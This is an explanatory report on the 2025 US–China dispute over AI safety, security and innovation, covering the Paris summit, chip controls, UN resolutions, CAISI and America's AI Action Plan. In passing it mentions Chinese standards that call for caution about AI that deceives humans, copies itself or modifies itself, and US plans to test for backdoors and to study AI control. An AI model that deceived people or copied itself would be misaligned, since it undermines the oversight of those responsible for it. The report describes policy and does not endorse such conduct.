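# The US–China Dispute over AI Safety, Innovation and National Security in 2025

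## What is the argument about, and what came before 2025?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2023, after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and governments began to take the pace of the technology seriously. The United States and China have the two leading AI industries. Through 2023 and 2024 their governments competed over the technology but also endorsed several of the same international texts about it. In 2025 their public positions diverged, most visibly at a summit in Paris that February, where China signed the closing statement and the United States did not.

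American officials have since argued that governments should put innovation first, and have accused authoritarian states of turning AI into a tool of surveillance and war. Chinese officials have presented their country as the one that takes safety seriously and shares its technology with poorer nations.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a risk. Officials in Washington and Beijing would both worry about a chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent, but only Beijing worries about one that describes how Taiwan became a democracy. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reports that sample test questions for a Chinese AI standard list that subject under "undermining national unity".

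The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

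The two countries also disagree about trade. Washington restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China, citing national security. Chinese diplomats routinely call this "overstretching national security", meaning that security is a pretext for holding back a competitor. The same chip can train a weather model or a targeting system, so it is hard to settle the question by looking at the chips alone.

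### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, while AI security means protecting AI systems, and the state, from hostile actors. A medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose is a safety failure, and a thief copying the model from the company's servers is a security failure. Many cases could be described by either word, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyber-attack, and governments can choose the one that suits them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The United States dropped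 "safety" from the name of its institute a few months later.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and only the context shows which a speaker intends. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that it can refer to the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss under "AI safety", to the cybersecurity of a model, or to control over politically sensitive content. Some analysts therefore write "safety/security" when the sense is unclear. For years, he notes, senior Party leaders promised to make AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the systems.

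The choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a document appears to cover. In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued requirements for companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to the Chinese public. The drafters' English title began "Basic security requirements", but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled their version TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). They explained in a footnote that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, and were less concerned with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

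A Chinese company must complete an *anquan* assessment when it registers such a service with the regulator. Translating *anquan* as "safety" makes the requirement resemble the testing that many Western researchers want their own governments to demand, while "security" makes it resemble state vetting. The assessment has elements of both. TC260 lists 31 risks that companies must screen for, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Companies must also control how their models answer questions about China's political system. A separate clause calls for caution about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. No single English word covers that range, so a reader who sees only one translation will misunderstand the document.

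### The forums and their powers

The AI summits are the newest forum where the two governments meet to discuss AI. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris. The summits have no charter and cannot make law. The host government sets the guest list and agenda, and the main product is a declaration that each government may sign or decline to sign. Their practical effect comes from side products, such as the safety pledges that AI companies made in Seoul. Attendance also matters. Sheehan writes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international AI governance, and that signing at Bletchley kept China involved in it.

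Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations that no court or agency enforces. It often adopts them by consensus, which means only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote. The Assembly can still ask the Secretary-General for reports, create new bodies and settle the wording that diplomats will quote for years afterwards.

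The Security Council has much greater legal power but is much harder to use. It has fifteen members and can impose obligations, including sanctions, on every UN member. The United States and China both hold permanent seats and can veto any substantive decision, so a binding Council measure on AI would need each of them to consent or at least abstain. The Council's early meetings on AI, from July 2023 onwards, were debates.

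Standards bodies write the definitions, test methods and technical specifications that engineers follow. The main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which run a joint committee on AI, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Their standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a large buyer requires compliance. A company whose own methods become the standard saves the cost of changing them. In China, TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most influential AI standards body, wrote its 2024 requirements to support government rules on generative AI, and companies must submit assessments based on those requirements to the regulator.

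### Chips, compute and open weights

The dispute over chips is older than any of the summits, and it began with the amount of arithmetic that AI requires. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced the same year, performs at best about 3 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second. At that speed, a single A100 would have needed roughly 32 years to train GPT-3. A thousand would have needed about twelve days, and in practice longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

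This processing power is usually called "compute". Developers of later models have used far more of it, and they also need it each time a model answers a question. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still train a model, but must accept a smaller one, a longer wait or a larger electricity bill, or find a more efficient method.

Very few companies can supply the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used that concentration to restrict China's access. It required a licence to sell China chips that exceeded set thresholds for processing power and for the speed of exchanging data with other chips, and it applied the rule to many chips that foreign factories make with American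 technology. It also restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and in October 2023 the Bureau changed its thresholds to cover those as well.

The Bureau justified the controls on the grounds that China's military could use such chips, including to develop weapons, and that the Chinese state used AI for surveillance. Beijing called them an abuse of export controls and took the matter to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that trade judges have no authority to review a country's decisions about its own security. What American officials said at the time can support both readings. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in technologies such as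 advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Such a lead has both military and commercial value, and he did not separate the two. The controls of 2025 and 2026 would intensify this argument.

Hardware controls do little to restrict a model once its developer has published it. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Officials on both sides tend to call such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires the code and the training data. A university or ministry can run the downloaded model on its own machines instead of a foreign company's servers, and adapt it to a local language. The developer cannot recall the files, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. Running a large model still takes good chips, so open weights reduce a poorer country's dependence on others but do not end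 it.

### Bletchley and the two UN resolutions

The chip controls were a year old by the time of the Bletchley summit, but China and the United States still signed the same declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists them among 28 countries, alongside the European Union. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, a few weeks after President Xi Jinping introduced his own Global AI Governance Initiative. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier AI. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which Britain later placed under the heading of security.

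The declaration already contained much of what each government would say in 2025. The signatories asked for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, accepted that each country might classify risks according to its national circumstances, and welcomed help for developing countries in building AI capacity. That breadth made the text easy to sign. Sheehan observes that it also created no new obligations, so he does not treat China's signature as proof that its top leaders shared the concern about extreme risks.

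On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments met the heads of AI companies to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States among the participants but not China, and none of the ten companies listed is Chinese.

The United States acted before China in the UN General Assembly, leading the drafting of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China was not among the first 55 sponsors but joined at the last minute, Bloomberg (2024) reported, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024. Member states called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law, and asked for safeguards and standards that work across borders. The American representative told the Assembly that the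 international community must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Eighteen months later, under a new US president, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI before the Security Council.

The UN's official Chinese version, *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024), translates "safe, secure and trustworthy" as *anquan* (安全), *kekao* (可靠) and *zhide xinlai* (值得信赖). *Kekao* means "reliable", and the translators used it again a few words later for the English "reliable". Little is lost, since *anquan* can cover both "safe" and "secure", but Chinese readers see "reliable" in place of "secure".

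On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as resolution 78/311. Capacity building is the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern a technology. The resolution encouraged richer members to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. It noted both the benefits and the potential risks of open models. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it, according to the Associated Press report *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, published by ABC News. Like the earlier American resolution, it left out military uses of AI, which the two governments discussed in separate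 talks.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that day that his government also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The Assembly adopted more modest wording, which recognised "an important role" for the UN system in AI capacity building and supported a "central and coordinating role" for it only in international development cooperation. China had won agreement on aid and the UN's part in delivering it, but who should govern AI was still undecided.

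Fu thanked the United States for its help with the resolution and, at the same press conference, attacked it over technology. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu called the measure a sanction and said it would divide the world over standards and rules. He said it did not fit with the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that the Assembly had just called for. The American-led resolution of March used almost the same phrase, so he was holding Washington to words it had sponsored. Neither resolution defines "non-discriminatory", however, so an American official could answer that a restriction on security grounds does not discriminate.

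## What did each side say at the Paris summit in February 2025?

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. President Xi sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as his special representative.

Zhang spoke on Monday and Vance on Tuesday, so Zhang could not have been replying to Vance. The closest thing to a direct Chinese reply came on Wednesday in Beijing, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Vance's remarks in a few sentences.

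### Zhang's address and the Élysée dinner

Zhang said China would work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share the results, according to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), state news agency Xinhua's summary of the address. He asked governments to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He offered Xi's 2023 initiative as China's contribution and invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

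Few governments would object to any of this, and the conference was the only promise Zhang made that was specific enough to check later. Xinhua's summary does not mention the United States, chips or export controls. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, addressed the dispute more directly at a side event the same day, when she said that governance of AI safety should rise above geopolitical interference, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

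That evening Vance walked out of a dinner for leaders at the Élysée Palace around the time Zhang spoke. According to a French commentary that Worldcrunch published in English, he left just before Zhang took the floor. According to Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, which relays the Telegraph's account, he left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". Dominique Seux, a French journalist at the dinner, thought Vance had heard the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism", but this is one guest's guess at his motive. The next morning Vance thanked President Macron for the "lovely dinner" and did not mention Zhang.

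### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, and the transcript is in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said at the start that he had not come to talk about "AI safety", which he recalled had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, but about "AI opportunity". Governments tend to be too cautious about new technology, he said, and AI called for the opposite. He then gave four aims:

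- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be the partner that other countries choose.
- Governments should not regulate the industry so heavily that they kill it.
- American AI should be free of ideological bias and should never become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance spent much of his speech on regulation and aimed most of his criticism at Europe. He said that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, led to the policing of opinions. He also said that the EU's data-protection law cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. He added that America "cannot and will not" accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

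He also questioned the motives of companies that ask for safety rules. He argued that the most insistent are very often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed rule would benefit the public or the company. The question is fair because a large firm can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a small one. However, it does not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can fear its own technology and also be pleased that a rule would burden its competitors.

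Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He invited other countries to follow the American model, which his government was then writing into an AI action plan. Kratsios opposed international rules more strongly at the Security Council seven months later.

In the last minute of his speech, Vance conceded that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay, and he had earlier dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He did take seriously the danger of an enemy possessing AI. He described holding the sword of Lafayette, the French marquis who fought for American independence, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. This comparison makes the risk depend on who owns the technology,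 and it leaves out the unintentional harm that had also worried the signatories at Bletchley.

His remarks on authoritarian states lasted less than two minutes. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had weaponised AI software to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". He added that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and make propaganda against other countries. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections, and close off adversaries' paths to threatening capabilities.

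Vance then warned governments against buying technology from authoritarian states. He said these states had long exported cheap, subsidised products, from security cameras to 5G equipment, and that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He cited no evidence for these charges. He did not name China, but the description fits it better than any other country, since Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Huawei are among the largest suppliers of cameras and 5G equipment.

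He ended the warning with a Silicon Valley saying, that if you are not paying for the product, you are the product. Critics have usually applied it to American companies that rely on advertising, but some listeners probably thought of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a powerful model for free three weeks earlier. The saying fits DeepSeek's app, which sends users' words to the company's servers, better than it fits the open-weight model, which people can download and run without sending DeepSeek anything.

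### The statement and the refusals to sign

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states approved the summit's closing text as a non-binding instrument on 6 February. Vance spoke five days later, so the text was not a response to his speech.

In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories agreed on six priorities: wider access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, a good outcome for workers, environmental sustainability, and more coordination in international governance. Nine countries, not including the United States or China, had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed others to study its effect on jobs.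 They reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed. When governments later held such a dialogue, the United States took part at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Only one short paragraph of the statement's six dealt with safety, so Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) gave it a misleading label. The signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but they did not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm or mention biological weapons or cyber-attacks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was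 too vague, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

China could sign without giving up much. The signatories supported AI that is "human rights based", which is hard to reconcile with political censorship. But they also supported open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which lets each government apply its own laws, such as China's rules on political content. Nobody would inspect or report on what a signatory did afterwards.

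Press counts of the signatories vary. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries. The list that the French presidency released on 11 February has 73 entries, but it names Estonia twice and includes international organisations, research institutes and one company, Hugging Face. Without the duplicate and the non-country entries, it has 57 countries, including China, India, Japan and every EU member. A copy from the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, not counting the EU and the African Union Commission.

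Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the statement, and Vance did not mention it in his speech. PYMNTS cited an unnamed source close to the organisers who had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. That resistance cannot fully explain the refusal, because the statement imposed no regulations. Several of the statement's aims were close to Vance's own, including thriving innovation, more productive workers and a market that a few large firms do not control. Comparing the two texts suggests that the passages on sustainability and UN-led governance were more likely obstacles, since they have no counterpart in his speech.

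Britain's government said it had not signed the statement because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told reporters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. A British official also complained to the press about wording that Britain could not amend. The security objection is a little awkward, because a footnote confines the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had hosted the first of those. Britain's concern may have been the lack of warnings about cyber-attacks and biotechnology, which the statement could have included without discussing military uses.

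The two refusals were therefore not refusals of safety obligations, since the statement contained none, and China did not accept any by signing it.

### Guo's reply

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), records Guo speaking about the summit twice. When a reporter from Chinese state television first asked him to describe it, he said that participants had praised China's progress, and that China's signature showed its "positive attitude" towards developing and governing AI. He also said that the summit had released its statement and spoken highly of China's effort to pass the 2024 resolution on capacity building.

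If he meant the statement, he overstated it. The signatories acknowledged "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in a list of existing initiatives, but they did not name China or the resolution. He was right that they listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, as a coming milestone. It was one of four events on that list.

A reporter from Agence France-Presse then asked Guo to respond to the American refusal to sign and to two of Vance's charges: that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens, and that they subsidised cheap technology for export. Guo said that China took AI safety and security seriously, supported innovation by Chinese companies and had helped developing countries build capacity. He said it wanted AI technology to be open source and AI services to be easier to obtain. He objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference",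 to overstretching the concept of national security, and to politicising trade and technology.

The table sets his answer against what Vance had alleged or promised the day before.

| Vance, 11 February | Guo, 12 February |
|---|---|
| Adversaries use AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech | No reply |
| Authoritarian regimes subsidise technology exports | No reply on subsidies; China favours open source and wider access |
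| Countries that partner with them lose control of their information infrastructure | No reply on control; China has helped developing countries build capacity |
| Authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and put it to military use | No reply; the reporter had not raised it |
| Washington will keep AI and chips from adversaries | China opposes overstretching national security and politicising trade |

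Guo did not deny the charge of surveillance and censorship, though the reporter had asked directly about control of citizens. Spokesmen often avoid repeating an accusation, so his silence is not an admission. His objection about national security does not rebut the charge, because even if Washington is using security as a cover for commercial advantage, Beijing could still be using AI to censor and watch its citizens.

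Vance did not address the Chinese complaint that security is a pretext, and a Chinese diplomat could cite parts of his speech to support it. He said that "to safeguard America's advantage" the administration would make sure that the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States with American chips. He presented this as a matter of leadership, some minutes before he mentioned theft or adversaries. As with Sullivan's 2022 remark about keeping a large lead, the commercial and military reasons are hard to separate.

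Both governments said they supported innovation. Vance wanted to "unleash our most brilliant innovators", Guo said that China backed its entrepreneurs, and Zhang had called for cooperation on innovation the day before Vance spoke. But Vance favored light regulation at home and a protected American lead, while the Chinese officials spoke of cross-border cooperation and open models. That approach would also benefit Chinese companies by giving them easier access to foreign technology and more users for their own.

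Each also accused the other of bringing ideology into AI. Vance meant the content that models produce, and recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as black, while Guo meant a government's choice of trading partners.

Guo had not criticised the American refusal to sign, but the state press soon used it to promote Xi's governance initiative. Cao (2025) wrote in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, that the American absence from the pledge gave the initiative "greater relevance".

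### European criticism

European criticism was directed more at Washington than at Beijing. The French commentary in Worldcrunch described the refusal as another American withdrawal from international cooperation, but also said that US–China rivalry was "polluting" international negotiations. Macron had said on the Monday that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China. Xinhua reported that, in his meeting with Zhang, he also reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", the French term for not depending on any outside power. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the result as a widening "three-way rift".

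Vance and his hosts were closer on regulation than his tone suggested. Macron called for "simplifying" French and European rules so that AI could advance, according to PBS's *At a high-stakes AI summit in Paris, Vance makes his debut*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment on the day of Vance's speech. Semafor reported that Europe seemed to be reconsidering its strict rules.

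## What does the US government mean when it puts innovation before safety?

The administration set out the policy behind Vance's Paris speech in an executive order in January 2025, a Commerce Department statement in June and an action plan in July. In these documents, officials rejected most binding rules for AI companies but kept much of the work that the Biden administration had called AI safety, usually describing it as national security.

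### The order and the renamed institute

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes to the US Code published by Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

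In an executive order, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. The word "safe" occurs only once in Trump's order, where it cites the title of Biden's. Under this policy, safety work was most likely to survive if officials could argue that it served dominance or national security.

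On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security", but gave no example. Chinese diplomats say much the same about American chip controls, but Lutnick was complaining about rules on American companies.

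At an awards event that evening he described CAISI as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The organiser's account, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), has Trump "closing" the old institute, while the department wrote of "transforming" it. The department's description fits the new mandate better. It gave CAISI six tasks:

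- write guidelines on securing AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries
- look for backdoors and hostile influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinate testing with the defence and intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international standards

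The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" gave CAISI less scope to test for loss of control, because the evidence for that risk still came mostly from laboratory experiments and forecasts. The list did not include bias or misinformation.

Lutnick indicated that the new name would not mean abandoning safety concerns, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the change was a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to speed and global competitiveness. CAISI's mandate gives both views some support, because the testing continued but CAISI also became an advocate for the industry abroad.

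### The action plan and the "AI alliance"

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to CSET, it was written by Michael Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They said that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The introduction appears in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), annotated by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rest is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies.

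The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. CSET stressed that it consists of proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do. Trump put some of them into effect the same day with orders on data-centre permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI" in government.

The third pillar has seven sections, three of them on export controls. The first section is about getting other countries to choose American suppliers. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio proposed exporting America's "full AI technology stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". A ministry that bought only the chips could run a Chinese model on them, so selling the whole stack as a package gives American companies a better chance of supplying every layer. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies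 to propose packages and select from the proposals. Agencies such as the State Department and the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange the deals. Trump's export order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme.

The three officials called leaving foreign demand unmet an "unforced error" because buyers would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. Janet Egan, a researcher at CNAS, described the approach as a marked change from Biden's, which relied heavily on restricting chip exports and culminated in a worldwide framework that angered allies. Trump rescinded that framework.

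Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for American dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. He pointed out that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and feared that Washington would use that dependence against them as it had used trade. The plan may have worried them more by also suggesting tariffs against partners that sell adversaries the technology Washington withholds.

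A separate section of the pillar is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others, and complains that too many of their efforts have:

- advocated burdensome regulations
- promoted vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas" that do not match American values
- come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance

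Only the complaint about surveillance standards is about China, which does not belong to the G7 or the OECD. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but the US government supported it at the time. The surveillance complaint is more serious, because a technical standard can determine what a camera system records about the people it films, but the plan names no company or standard.

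America's AI Action Plan recommended using the US position in international AI governance bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. It did not propose leaving any of them, and its position was milder than the one Kratsios took at the Security Council two months later. The plan also asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first results, on DeepSeek, that autumn.

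America's AI Action Plan is closer to Beijing's position on open models than the exchange between Vance and Guo suggests. The plan says that open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that government should support them but let each developer decide whether to release one. Caleb Withers of CNAS agreed with the priority, since Chinese open models were by then ahead of American ones in capability and use. He added that a 2024 Commerce Department report had left open the possibility of restricting such models later, and that the plan arguably did too.

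### Safety work under the name of security

The action plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", as the law firm Steptoe pointed out under the heading "AI Safety By Another Name?", but it does address the subject. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyber-attacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it recommends that CAISI test for these risks together with the developers. It reasons that because America leads the field, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. A test of whether a chatbot can help a novice make a nerve agent would be much the same whether the aim was to protect the public or to anticipate an enemy.

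America's AI Action Plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against inputs designed to mislead it. The plan's stated reason was that the armed forces cannot easily use an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want the same research.

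The plan is stricter on biology. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. The plan calls for requiring every institution with federal research funding to use such suppliers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". It also calls for suppliers to share data to spot fraudulent or malicious customers.

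The table shows who would have to comply with some of the plan's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|
| CAISI tests frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | Nobody; developers take part by agreement |
| DARPA leads research on interpretability, control and robustness | Nobody |
| A new centre encourages operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings about AI threats | Nobody |
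| Researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | Institutions with federal research funding |
| The government buys language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias" | Developers that sell to the government |

Both requirements come with federal money, and one concerns a model's opinions rather than the harm it might do. Withers sympathised with the officials who would have to apply it, because ideological bias "can be in the eye of the beholder" and often emerges unintentionally in training.

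The change was partly one of vocabulary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that CAISI's testing of models for weapons and cyber risks began under Biden, and a DARPA programme on interpretability would have fitted easily into his administration's plans. The substantive changes were that developers no longer had to report their tests to the government and that officials lost interest in many harms to individuals. The plan calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". It also tells the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risks, although CSET noted that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation. A test for weapons knowledge would not detect a bank's AI system wrongly refusing someone a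 loan, which is a safety failure in the ordinary sense.

### The argument for light regulation, and its critics

The plan quotes Vance's claim in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which can bear the costs of compliance more easily than small firms. But lawmakers can exempt small developers. Biden's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the number used to train GPT-3, and few start-ups could afford to train such a model. Vance's argument is stronger against broad laws that cover every business using AI.

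Supporters also argue that China would catch up if American companies had to wait months for approval and Chinese companies did not. But Chinese companies also face a check, under the *anquan* assessment rules for generative AI. Chinese developers had still overtaken American ones in open models by July 2025. The Chinese assessments may take less time than tests for dangerous capabilities would, so the comparison does not prove that American rules would be harmless.

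Another argument for keeping a lead is that it gives the US time to make AI safer. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, made this argument in October 2026 when he introduced a bipartisan bill on protecting American models from theft, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Every month that China could not steal American progress, he said, was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". This argument justifies protecting the lead only if someone uses the time to build the safeguards.

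America's AI Action Plan also gave AI's "early stage" as a reason for waiting to regulate. If a regulator writes a test into law too soon, companies may have to keep passing it after researchers have found a better one. The plan proposed improving the tests used to measure AI systems and suggested that regulators explore using them "over time" when applying existing law.

Some of the criticism came from the right. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the plan's ambition to speed up innovation. But its paper *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed the poor understanding of how models work among the "high-stakes gaps" that might need more federal involvement. The administration's plan does include a research programme on that subject, but gives it no budget or deadline.

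CSET judged the plan against its own goals and criticised it for not mentioning immigration. Many of the companies and organisations that the White House consulted, including Google, had said that America needed skilled immigrants to keep its advantage in AI talent.

Chilukuri objected to the plan's treatment of the states. Congress had just removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and he thought the administration was now seeking a similar effect by directing federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules. The plan promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but federal agencies would decide which laws those are. This matters because there are few federal obligations, and states have written many of the binding rules. By October 2026, some states required AI companies to publish transparency plans or report serious incidents, and Illinois required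 safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

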